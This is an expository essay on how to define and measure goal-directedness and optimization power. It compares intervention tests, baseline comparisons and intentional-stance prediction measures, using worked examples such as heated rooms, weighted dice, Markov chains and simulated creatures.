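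A change to a mechanism has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it, so Kenton and colleagues imagine many repeated trials with the change present in all of them. A change in a single trial, after the mouse has finished learning, would only show how the mouse reacts to a surprise.

The proof that the procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals depends on several assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which real mice don't do. If any assumption fails, the procedure may find decisions where there are none.

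### The thermostat and the process that made it

To apply the test to a thermostat, suppose we secretly replace the heater with a cooler of the same strength. At 20 degrees, the heated room's thermostat calls for 2 degrees per hour of heat. It now gets 2 degrees of cooling instead, and another 2 degrees leak out, so the room cools by 4 degrees per hour. The thermostat then calls for more heat, which produces more cooling, and the error grows. Because the thermostat's rule doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the device is not an agent. By the same test, the cellar isn't one either, since the ground's rule for exchanging heat wouldn't adapt.

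*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also excludes thermostats because they cannot adapt in this way, though it treats agency in general as a matter of degree.

The answer changes if we include the people who designed the thermostat. They would have wired it the other way round if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They also count a program whose policy was learned by trial and error and then frozen, if its training process is included, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

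In the discussion under *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton's forum post introducing the paper, co-author Tom Everitt says that a thermostat "inherits its agency" from its designers. He likewise treats a spinal reflex as reflecting a decision by evolution, because the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world.

This explains why we tend to attribute a goal to the thermostat but not to the warm ground. It also means, however, that a system's present behavior doesn't determine whether it has a goal. Suppose a cheat weights a die to show extra sixes, and a careless factory produces another die with the same weights. The cheat would have favored a different face if the game had rewarded it, so the first die and its maker together pass the test. The factory's die doesn't pass, although no one could tell the two dice apart by throwing them.

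*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) describes a test that doesn't depend on how a machine was created. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) A machine passes if we can assign a belief to each of its internal states so that the beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires and the machine's outputs are optimal given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs may be false, so a machine can pass even if it does badly in its actual surroundings. This keeps the goal tied to the machine, but we have to know how the machine would respond to its possible inputs, including ones it may never receive.

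### Redirecting a system to another target

Flint's *retargetability* depends on a different intervention, a very small change that gives a system a new target without making it less robust. A ball in a valley is not retargetable, because we would have to reshape the valley to make the ball settle somewhere else. A robot that moves a vase to a certain spot is retargetable, because a small change to its memory will make it take the vase to another spot and overcome obstacles just as well as before.

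Flint considers a tree an intermediate case. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but not its tendency to grow to full size. To make it grow differently shaped leaves, we would have to change the genetic code in all its cells at once.

A reader of Flint's essay observed that it is easier to retarget an agent through its sensors than through its actuators, the parts that act on the world. We can make a heating system aim for a higher temperature by turning up the dial or making its thermometer read too low, while a more powerful heating element should leave the final temperature unchanged. This holds exactly for the room with integral control, where doubling the heater's output leaves the average at 20, but only approximately for the ordinary heated room, where the average rises to about 21.1. The reader suggested that an agent's goal might be located at the last point in the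 causal chain where a change still alters the target.

This answer is more specific than one based on a long-run distribution, because it identifies a part of the mechanism. But passive systems can have such a part too. If a valve mixes cold water into the hot spring under the cellar, turning it slightly could make the cellar's average temperature much lower, and the cellar would return to the new average as reliably as it did to the old one.

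Some capable systems are also hard to retarget. The best chess programs rely on heuristics and endgame tables that are useful only for winning. If we changed such a program's aim to keeping as many pawns as possible, it would pursue the new aim much less well than the old one. A robot that stored its target in three places and followed the majority would ignore a change to any one copy, but this redundancy wouldn't make it less goal-directed.

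Kenton and colleagues add that we can't use retargetability to identify which part of a system is making decisions, because changing almost any variable alters the outcome somehow.

### Choosing the variables

Their own test is sensitive to what the modeler includes. They describe a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. The test gives a different result for each set of variables:

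| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | A certain kind of thermometer |

Each row is a sensible description, and Kenton and colleagues accept that decisions and goals exist only relative to such a choice.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the forum post, raised the harder problem of how to divide a physical system into ordinary variables and mechanisms. We would need to know what counts as a policy, and which internal states represent the effects of actions. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to do it. Everitt replied that repeated trials provide a natural division, with mechanisms being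 whatever stays fixed within a trial but can change between trials. That works for the mouse, but a patrol or a heartbeat isn't divided into trials.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalizes the point. It argues that we can't say whether a system is an agent until we have chosen its boundary, the causal variables, a principle for recognizing goals, and the changes in behavior that count as adaptation. It calls these choices arbitrary. That may be too strong, since some lead to much better explanations than others, but a stationary distribution doesn't determine any of these choices.

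### What a stationary record leaves out

Suppose a second mouse always sets off to the right, wherever the cheese is. As long as the ice and the cheese keep their usual probabilities, both mice make the same choices and get the cheese 70% of the time. In a stationary process the mechanisms never change, so the record contains no case where an adaptive mouse would behave differently from a rigid one. Kenton and colleagues assume that experimental data are available, and leave it to future work to determine when observation alone would be enough.

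Scrambling has a similar problem. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulated agent always starts with the correct target, so intact runs never include one where it starts out heading left while the food is on the right. To predict the effect of scrambling, we need to know what happens from such combinations of states, which have probability zero in the original distribution, and Birkhoff's theorem gives no information about them either.

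We can sometimes calculate the effect of scrambling from passive observation alone. If noise takes the system and its environment through every combination of states, a long record of both gives us all the transition probabilities we need. This requires the sequence of states, not just the share of time spent in each, and it assumes that we have recorded everything that matters. Biehl and Virgo similarly call it a strong assumption that we know a system's physical dynamics.

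Even an actual experiment can mislead if we overlook a backup. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a fairly good Go player with the champion Shin Jinseo standing behind them. If the player dies or starts making terrible moves, Shin takes over and is more likely to win. Removing the player therefore improves their side's chances, though the player was not trying to lose. We could get the right answer by removing Shin as well, but only if we knew he was there.

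## Third repair: comparison with what would happen without the supposed optimizer

If we take the heater out of the heated room, the average temperature falls from 20 degrees to 10. The unheated room has no such part to take out. Under the third repair, a system has a regime as its goal only if that regime is far from the one that would exist without the supposed optimizer. The *baseline dynamics* are the behavior we assume would occur without it.

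### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives the best-known version. It needs an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and a baseline distribution $p_0$ that describes their probabilities in the absence of optimization. To score an outcome $x$, we add up the baseline probability of everything at least as good as $x$ and take the negative logarithm:

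$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2 p_0(\{y: y\succeq x\})$$

The second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews this and related proposals, and the discussion below it gives the example of a robot that tidies rooms. If the robot's builder thinks the room would have a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without it, a tidy room scores 11 bits.

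Suppose that temperatures closer to 20 degrees are better in the heated room. With the heater off, the temperature would have a mean of 10 and a variance of 5, and it would be within a degree of 20 about once in 36,000 readings. A temperature of 19 or 21 therefore scores about 15.1 bits.

A result can score high and still be evidence against an optimizer. As a reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out, if we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against one, even though a result that good would arise without an optimizer only 1 time in 1,024.

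### From outcomes to regimes

A regime is a whole distribution, and its definition includes no ordering. We can still adapt the measure by taking the relative entropy $D(\pi\|\pi_0)$ of the regime $\pi$ with respect to the baseline regime $\pi_0$.

Suppose an optimizer prevents every outcome outside some set $A$ and leaves the relative probabilities inside $A$ unchanged. Then $\pi(x)=\pi_0(x)/\pi_0(A)$ for each $x$ in $A$, so $D(\pi\|\pi_0)=-\ln\pi_0(A)$. If $A$ is the set of outcomes at least as good as a given outcome, this is Yudkowsky's score for that outcome, in nats instead of bits. Any other regime confined to $A$ has a larger divergence from the baseline.

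For two normal distributions with means $m$ and $m_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma_0$,

$$D(\pi\|\pi_0)=\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(m-m_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

The heated room has a mean of 20 and a variance of 1, so it scores 0.80 + 10.1 − 0.5 = 10.4 nats, or 15.0 bits, when compared with the same room with the heater off.

The die, the rotating point and the rock contain no part that we would call an optimizer, so the only baseline for each is its own dynamics. A process compared with itself scores zero, so we assign none of them a goal. Ergodicity doesn't change this result, because it guarantees that a process has a regime but not that this regime differs from the baseline's.

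The score measures how much difference the heater makes, not whether the difference is an improvement. A faulty machine that cools the room to an average of 0 degrees, with a variance of 1, also scores 15.0 bits. Yudkowsky's measure scores it at almost 0 bits, because the room would nearly always be closer to 20 degrees without it.

Side effects also raise the score, since adding variables to the description can never reduce relative entropy. If we include the air outside, the heat that leaks from the room counts as further optimization. Yudkowsky's ordering leaves such effects out. In his example, someone forces a switch into the position that saves the world and, as the second law of thermodynamics requires, releases a photon of waste heat. The ordering ignores where the photon goes because nobody cares about that.

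Because the score compares only regimes, it does not detect differences in the order of states. The circulating chain has the same invariant distribution as the three-state chain, so its score against that chain is zero, even though a robot following the circulating chain would make 17 deliveries per 100 steps instead of 15.

### How much better an outcome is

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that also gives more credit when the outcome is much better than the alternatives. This is difficult because utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the score shouldn't change if we double them all or add five to each.

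One attempt measures utility from the worst possible outcome and asks what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This share depends on outcomes that never happen. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, achieving the best scores 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome, worth −1,000 and with probability zero, raises this to 1.58 bits, which is Yudkowsky's score. (The post expects a disaster of this kind to push the score toward zero, but its formula implies the opposite.)

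Another proposal, by John Wentworth, converts utilities into a probability distribution, so that maximizing utility is the same as shortening the description of the outcome. But each extra unit of utility then counts as one bit, so doubling every utility doubles the bits.

The same problem arises for any score that averages the scores of single outcomes over a distribution, ranks distributions in the same order as expected utility, and gives the baseline zero. Two quantities whose averages rank all distributions alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. So any such score is the gain in expected utility over the baseline, in some unit, and expressing it in bits adds nothing to the utility function we started with.

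### Which baseline

*How to measure optimisation power* objects to the usual gloss on Yudkowsky's measure, in which a solution worth 19.9 bits is one that would take a million random tries to match. It asks what exactly a random try is. The answer has a large effect on the scores of our two rooms, which have identical temperature records:

| Baseline | Heated room (bits) | Unheated room (bits) |
|---|---|---|
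| Heater removed | 15.0 | 0 |
| Thermometer disconnected | 0.58 | 0 |
| Every temperature from −10 to 50 equally likely | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Thermal equilibrium with the outside air | about 4 × 10²⁴ | about 4 × 10²² |

In the second row, the heater gets a constant reading of 20 degrees, as in the earlier experiment, so the mean stays at 20 but the variance rises to 5. Compared with no heater, this uncontrolled heater scores 14.4 bits. Nearly all of the heated room's 15 bits therefore come from having a source of heat rather than a thermostat.

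The uniform baseline in the third row brings back the triviality objection, because it gives both rooms the same score. The score also rises by one bit each time the range doubles. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example, which ranks the continued operation of the laws of physics above a vast number of ways of breaking them. If we count all these outcomes equally, anything that obeys the laws of physics gets a very high optimization score.

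The dummy variables that gave any system extra dimensions of recovery also inflate this score. Adding ten binary variables that the dynamics always resets to zero raises the unheated room's score against a uniform baseline by 10 bits. Adding them has no effect if the baseline dynamics also resets them, because they are then certain to be zero in both regimes. This is a good reason to take the baseline from a second process instead of a list of conceivable states.

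Garrett Baker, in the same discussion, objected that if the baseline consists of someone's beliefs, a person who fully understood an agent would never be surprised by it, so the agent would stop counting as an optimizer. One reply is that the baseline describes a world without the robot, and learning more about the robot doesn't change what would happen there. We can also replace the beliefs with a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and recording what happens each time.

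The reply works for robots and heaters, which we can remove and put back. It helps less when we can't say what should replace the supposed optimizer. Another participant noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem". Yudkowsky describes a similar effect in people, who take their own competence as the baseline. They give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if no chimpanzee could find it.

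### Passive dynamics and the cost of control

One branch of control theory includes the baseline in the definition of the problem. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, describes a system by its *passive dynamics* $p(x'|x)$, the transition probabilities when nobody controls it. A controller may replace these with any probabilities $u(x'|x)$ that don't make impossible transitions possible. Its cost at each step is $q(x)$ for being in state $x$, plus the relative entropy of $u$ with respect to $p$.

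Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin that costs 1 when it lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time has a control cost of ln 2, or 0.69. The best choice is to reduce the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38. The optimal behavior is therefore a compromise between always getting tails and what the coin would do without control.

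In continuous time, the control cost becomes the square of the control signal divided by twice the noise variance. It averages 1.67 bits per hour for the heated room. The 15 bits above measure how far the regime is from the baseline, while the control cost accumulates for as long as the heater runs.

*Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) proves that, under its conditions on the passive dynamics, the optimally controlled chain is aperiodic and has a unique invariant distribution, which makes it mixing if it has finitely many states. An optimal controller can therefore produce the kind of process the triviality objection is about, and an observer can detect the control only by comparing the process with the passive chain.

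This framework also recovers preferences from behavior. The optimal transition probabilities have the form

$$u^*(x'|x)=\frac{p(x'|x)\,z(x')}{\sum_y p(y|x)\,z(y)}$$

where $z$ measures the desirability of each state, taking its future into account. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, use this formula to infer $z$ and then the cost $q$ from observed transitions. In ordinary decision problems a continuum of cost functions would explain the same behavior, but here the passive dynamics leaves only one, apart from a constant in problems that run forever.

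But we have to choose the passive dynamics. If we take a fair die as the passive version of the weighted one, the cost of a six is 0.51 nats lower than that of any other face, while if we take the weighted die itself, every face has the same cost. The passive dynamics thus plays the same role as the reference measure in the example of the fly in two rooms. Dvijotham and Todorov criticize an earlier method for always assuming uniform passive dynamics, since physical systems often have motions of their own that a controller can exploit. Yamaguchi and colleagues applied this framework to their roundworms and took a steady course as the passive behavior. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* instead compares a mouse with a naive animal that doesn't know where the target platform is. That baseline isolates what the mouse has learned, because the naive animal also has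 goals.

Once we fix the passive dynamics, the description can be wrong, which is an advantage over the regime definition. Suppose we take the three-state chain as passive and try to explain the circulating chain as optimal control. From A, the controller makes moves to C less likely and leaves the probability of staying at A unchanged, so C must be 0.8 times as desirable as A. From B, it makes moves to C more likely and moves to A less likely, so C must be about 1.38 times as desirable as A. No single $z$ fits both ratios, so no cost that depends only on the state can explain the circulating chain.

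### Thermal equilibrium as the baseline

Physics seems to offer a baseline that nobody has to choose. An isolated system eventually reaches *thermal equilibrium*, where heat is evenly spread and all large-scale flows have stopped. We might say that a system has a goal only if something keeps it away from that state.

The enormous scores in the table come from this baseline. At equilibrium, a room whose air has a heat capacity of 60,000 joules per degree would differ from the outside temperature by about four trillionths of a degree. Any visible fluctuation is therefore extremely improbable under this baseline, including those that drafts and sunshine cause in the unheated room. The score equals the work we could in principle extract from the room, divided by a tiny energy that depends on the temperature. That work averages about 100 joules for the unheated room and 11,000 for the heated one.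 An AA battery in a drawer could supply roughly as much work as the heated room.

Another test looks at the dynamics instead of the distance from equilibrium. At thermal equilibrium a system satisfies detailed balance, so it makes each transition as often as the reverse one, and a film of it would look equally plausible backward. *Entropy production* measures departures from this. If $f_{xy}$ is the long-run frequency of moves from $x$ to $y$, the entropy production per step is

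$$\sum_{\text{pairs } x,y}(f_{xy}-f_{yx})\ln\frac{f_{xy}}{f_{yx}}$$

Entropy production is zero for the spinner and the three-state chain, and 0.043 nats for the circulating chain, although all three have the same invariant distribution. It therefore adds information that the regime definition leaves out. In a physical system, entropy production corresponds to heat and matter flowing through the system into its surroundings.

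We can't always see this in the record we have. The heated room burns fuel continuously, but its temperature, taken alone, fluctuates symmetrically in time and satisfies detailed balance exactly. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) instead associates equilibrium with flows that lead to a single stable point. By that criterion too, the heated room would look like a system at equilibrium, since its average motion leads to 20 degrees.

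Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as an attractor of a system far from equilibrium, and uses this definition to explain the classic signs of goal-directedness, including plasticity and persistence. The definition excludes the marble in the bowl. Samengo gives a reason to think some such restriction is necessary. A system that reaches the same end state from many starting states has to pass the information about where it started to something outside its boundary, so goal-directed behavior broadly requires a metabolism, even in a machine.

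But being out of equilibrium is very common. Heat flows steadily from the hot spring through the cellar to the cold air. The rock in the desert absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space. Even the die needs someone to keep throwing it, and each throw heats the table slightly. Requiring a system to be "far" from equilibrium may exclude some of these cases, but it can't exclude convection cells.

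### Convection cells and artificial creatures

If we heat a thin layer of fluid gently from below, heat passes through it while the fluid stays still. Beyond a critical temperature difference, the fluid starts to circulate in a regular pattern of cells. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) describes this as the canonical *dissipative structure*, an ordered pattern maintained by a continuous flow of energy. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) contrasts such structures with crystals, which stay ordered passively at an energy minimum. A convection cell is far from equilibrium and returns to its pattern, so Heylighen's definition seems to give it a goal.

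Some theorists accept this. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) describes convection patterns competing until one wins, and says that a system driven out of equilibrium responds in the "most optimal way" to get rid of the imposed differences. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) puts convection cells and intelligent agents on one continuum and distinguishes agents by their internal predictive structure, which allows more complex ways of dissipating energy.

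This proposal gives everything on the continuum the same goal. Heaters set to 18 and 20 degrees both turn fuel into waste heat, so dissipation alone doesn't explain why their rooms differ. Deacon and García-Valdecasas add a condition instead in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*. A self-organizing process tends to undermine itself. Convection, for example, evens out the temperature difference that drives it. They describe linked processes that together suppress this tendency because each produces the conditions that support and limit the other, which a single convection cell doesn't do. This condition concerns how the parts depend on each other, so we would have to examine the mechanism to check it.

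For some systems, the question of energy also doesn't arise. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, studied Lenia, a simulated grid in which each cell has an activity between 0 and 1 that rises or falls according to a weighted average of the activity in its neighborhood. Some rules and starting patterns produce compact "creatures" that travel across the grid and keep their shape. The researchers blocked out parts of the grid so that the update rule couldn't use information from them. They then released four kinds of creature in ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions.

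Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from the blocked regions, although nobody had designed or evolved them to do so. The fourth died on contact. To find out why the others turned, Cool and colleagues placed a small blind spot at each point of a creature's body. A blind spot on the right flank made the creature turn left, and one on the left flank made it turn right. Large turns happened only after long recoveries in which the creature became badly distorted, and the points that caused them lay next to points where a blind spot was fatal. The creatures can escape because they recover their shape without returning to their original heading.

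Cool and colleagues observe that the creatures in Lenia meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, yet Heylighen's restriction excludes them because Lenia has no obvious energy variable. They suggest ranking systems by the geometry of their attractors instead, on a scale that would also include the ball in the bowl. This objection to the restriction is only as strong as our confidence that the creatures have goals, and Cool and colleagues say only that the creatures' goal is "perhaps" to keep their shape.

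A defender of the restriction could also define disequilibrium without energy, since the formula for entropy production needs only transition frequencies. This definition would include traveling creatures in Lenia, but also a counter that repeats 1, 2, 3 forever. Both are deterministic and never make their moves in reverse, so the formula gives them infinite entropy production.

### Large effects without a goal

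Daniel Filan, who devised the case of the Go player, had earlier criticized definitions on which a system optimizes for something if there would be less of it without the system, or with the system's parts scrambled. He gave two counterexamples, a bottle cap and a liver. If an open bottle has a one-in-a-thousand chance of still holding its water after a year, a cap that keeps the water in scores about 10 bits, almost as much as the tidying robot. People without working livers earn no money, so these definitions would also count the liver as optimizing its owner's bank balance.

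*The ground of optimization* replies that the capped bottle isn't an optimizing system because the water only stays where it is. If we move a molecule outside the bottle, it has no tendency to go back in. In the liver case, Flint counts the person and the whole economy together as the optimizing system. Asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

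The answer about the bottle cap is convincing, and it suggests combining the baseline with the earlier recovery requirement. But accepting the answer about the liver means giving up the comparison this repair depends on, in which we remove a part to get a baseline and credit that part with the difference.

A reader of Flint's essay passed on an example from Ramana Kumar, in which someone adds a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy. Compared with the original galaxy, the result is extremely improbable, so the black hole gets a huge score for the outcome that a black hole exists. Requiring recovery helps less here than with the bottle cap because, although a displaced star may take up a new orbit, gas that loses energy through friction will still spiral inward from many starting points.

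The warm ground under the cellar passes the combined test. If we insulate the cellar from the ground, the cellar's temperature has a mean of 10 and a variance of 5, the same as the heated room's with the heater off. The ground therefore scores 15.0 bits, and the cellar returns to its regime after every displacement. The cellar scores zero only if we count the ground as part of the surroundings and leave it in place, and again we would draw that boundary only because we already know what heaters are.

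### Goals that would have been met anyway

The comparison can also miss a real goal. When the air outside is already at 20 degrees, a thermostat that holds the room at 20 with a variance of 1 scores only 0.58 bits against a baseline without it, though the thermostat itself hasn't changed. If the heated room has a second, identical heater that starts only when the first fails, removing the first changes nothing in the long run, so the first scores zero.

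Filan's Go player is in a similar position. Suppose the player wins 80% of games, and a champion who would otherwise take their place would win 95%. By Yudkowsky's measure, a win is worth only 0.07 bits because the baseline already makes it likely. Relative entropy gives the player 0.20 bits, but for making a win less likely. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the case better, at least against a weak opponent, because it applies to the whole system and doesn't depend on what would happen without the player.

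A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* suggested that we have misidentified the player's goal. A player who would rather play than hand over to a champion may be trying to win unaided, which would not happen without the player. The same commenter acknowledged that this reply lets us describe anything as optimizing for exactly what it does, unless we insist that goals be simple. The reply also doesn't fit a player who doesn't know the champion is there.

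We could instead remove both heaters from the baseline. The room's average then falls to 10 degrees, and the pair scores 15.0 bits whichever heater was running.

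## Whether describing a goal predicts better than describing the dynamics

With every repair so far, we have looked for a physical or causal difference between things like heaters and things like warm ground. We could instead say that a system has a goal only if describing the goal lets us predict its behavior more accurately, or in fewer words, than describing its dynamics does.

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When we take the *physical stance*, we predict a system from its makeup and the laws of physics. When we take the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and expect it to do what its beliefs and desires recommend. For Dennett, we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to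 reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the set point" are about equally short. A neural network that plays Go well is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning takes only a few words to state. If we know that goal, we can predict that the network will beat us even if we can't predict any of its moves.

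### A goal for every system

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the intentional stance. It describes a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. An observer interprets the system by imagining an environment that sends the system inputs, reacts to its outputs, and sometimes registers a success the system can't see. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The environment then represents both what the system believes about the world and what it wants.

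Every system has an interpretation of this kind. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, defines a "doom" environment in which every policy has zero chance of success. Every policy is therefore optimal there, so we can describe a rock, a die or a person as acting optimally in a world where it can't succeed. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* recalls a similar result about inferring goals from behavior, that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does.

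We could exclude the doom environment by requiring that the system's policy be the only optimal one, so that the goal determines the behavior. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such a goal if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, they build an environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step, as long as the system has always followed the policy. After any other output, the environment permanently becomes the doom environment. This policy is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy might depart from it before the first success and then fail forever, so its chance of success is lower.

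A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of other policies and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one policy in the mixture must do at least as well as the average. So in any environment where the weighted die is optimal, some fixed rule for choosing the faces does equally well.

The uniqueness requirement therefore excludes the die, the three-state chain and the noisy thermostat. But it also excludes a guard who patrols at random so that burglars can't predict the route, while a counter that repeats 1, 2, 3 forever meets it. It separates deterministic systems from random ones, which isn't the distinction we wanted. The constructed goal is also circular, since the goal is just to behave exactly as the system does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an interpretation would often be useful for a real agent, and concede that their framework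 can't yet rank interpretations. They call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognize agents by some special feature of their behavior.

The theorem assumes that the competing policies can use unlimited memory. Without memory, a random policy can be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues use the example of an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember passing the first. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half.

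The same reasoning gives the weighted die a goal. Suppose we consider only policies without memory, and success means getting exactly five sixes and three of each other face in the first 20 throws. The die's own probabilities, 0.25 and 0.15, are the only ones that maximize the chance of success, which is about 0.1%. But the counts in this goal are just the die's probabilities multiplied by 20.

We could exclude this goal by requiring an interpretation to remain valid as events unfold. If all five sixes come up in the first ten throws, the best policy from then on would never show a six, but the die's chance of showing one doesn't change. But this requirement doesn't exclude the theorem's interpretations. McGregor and colleagues show that, without memory limits, an initially optimal policy stays optimal as long as we update the environment on the system's inputs and outputs and on the assumption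 that success hasn't happened yet.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues do rank interpretations, by comparing how well they predict. Let $M_g$ be the probability that a collection of agent models gives to the observed outputs, given the inputs, and let $M_d$ be the corresponding probability for a collection of device models. A device model maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent model has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If we start out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

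$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

They tested this on an object that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each agent model aims for one of the balloons. Each device model chooses a move from the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the object. The costs below are negative log probabilities, so a lower cost means a better prediction:

| Behavior | Cost as device (nats) | Cost as agent (nats) | Probability of agent |
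|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The circling object repeats a pattern as regularly as any ergodic process could, and the test still classifies it as a device, as it should. An agent can perform badly and still count as an agent, as the object that takes 66 steps does. In the last row, guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would give a log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, which is lower than either model's. The probability of 0.92 that the random mover is a device therefore means only that the device models predicted its moves less badly than the agent models did.

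The comparison also depends on how we penalize computation. In the most general version, Orseau and colleagues include every computable device and give shorter programs more weight. But a device program can contain a planner and a goal, so the agent description can never beat the device description by more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of the planner. They consider also penalizing device programs for running time, but agent models would face no such penalty for planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for describing a goal. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

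### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random behavior instead of with a device. For a utility function $U$, they consider the policies that are as random as possible while achieving a given expected utility. There is one such policy for each level of competence in a simple decision, ranging from the worst possible performance to the best. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, asks how much better the most accurate of these policies predicts the system's decisions than uniform guessing does:

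$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\rho)=\max_{q\in Q_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\sum_t\left(\ln q(d_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{N_t}\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the system's actual policy, $Q_U$ is the set of policies just described, $d_t$ is a decision, $s_t$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $N_t$ is the number of options.

In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see it goes toward it 80% of the time. Predicting the mouse's choice from the goal of getting cheese gives an average log probability of −0.50 at best, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always goes right scores zero, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict its choice.

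The score doesn't change if we double every utility, which avoids a problem with some measures of optimization power. It is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because the goal predicts both equally well once we allow for the worst possible performance. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give the avoider a negative score instead.

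The result depends heavily on which variables the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, as McGregor and colleagues' theorem might lead us to expect. The 1, 2, 3 counter then scores ln 3, or 1.10 nats per step. The weighted die scores 0.022 nats per throw, the difference between its entropy and a fair die's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by choosing targets outside the system's actions, such as the cheese. They point out that we can't compute the measure from passive observation alone, because we have to know what other policies would achieve in the same environment.

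Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't require a particular goal. They compare choosing a policy at random with choosing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. In small random environments with ten states and four actions, policies generated from rewards stayed in the same state less often, and how often a policy did this was the best single clue to how it had been generated.

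They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on math problems. Some versions learned from errors on every token (a word or part of one), and others only from errors on one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell these versions apart, even on a second set of problems. This shows that the training method leaves a detectable trace, but the link between learning from a few tokens and having a goal is only an analogy.

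### The goal of being distributed as π

We can now test the regime definition by its predictions. Suppose we say that a chain's goal is to be distributed as π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and use this to predict each successive state. Knowing nothing else, we would give A, B and C those probabilities at every step. The table compares this with uniform guessing and with using the transition probabilities:

| Average cost per step (nats) | Spinner | Three-state chain | Circulating chain |
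|---|---|---|---|
| All states equally likely | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Goal of being distributed as π | 1.030 | 1.030 | 1.030 |
| Transition probabilities | 1.030 | 0.957 | 0.946 |

The goal predicts better than guessing in every case, by 0.069 nats per step, so all three processes would seem slightly goal-directed if compared only with random behavior. But the goal never predicts better than the dynamics. For the spinner, the two descriptions are the same, because both only assign each state its probability in π. For the other two chains, the goal leaves out the order of events and predicts worse.

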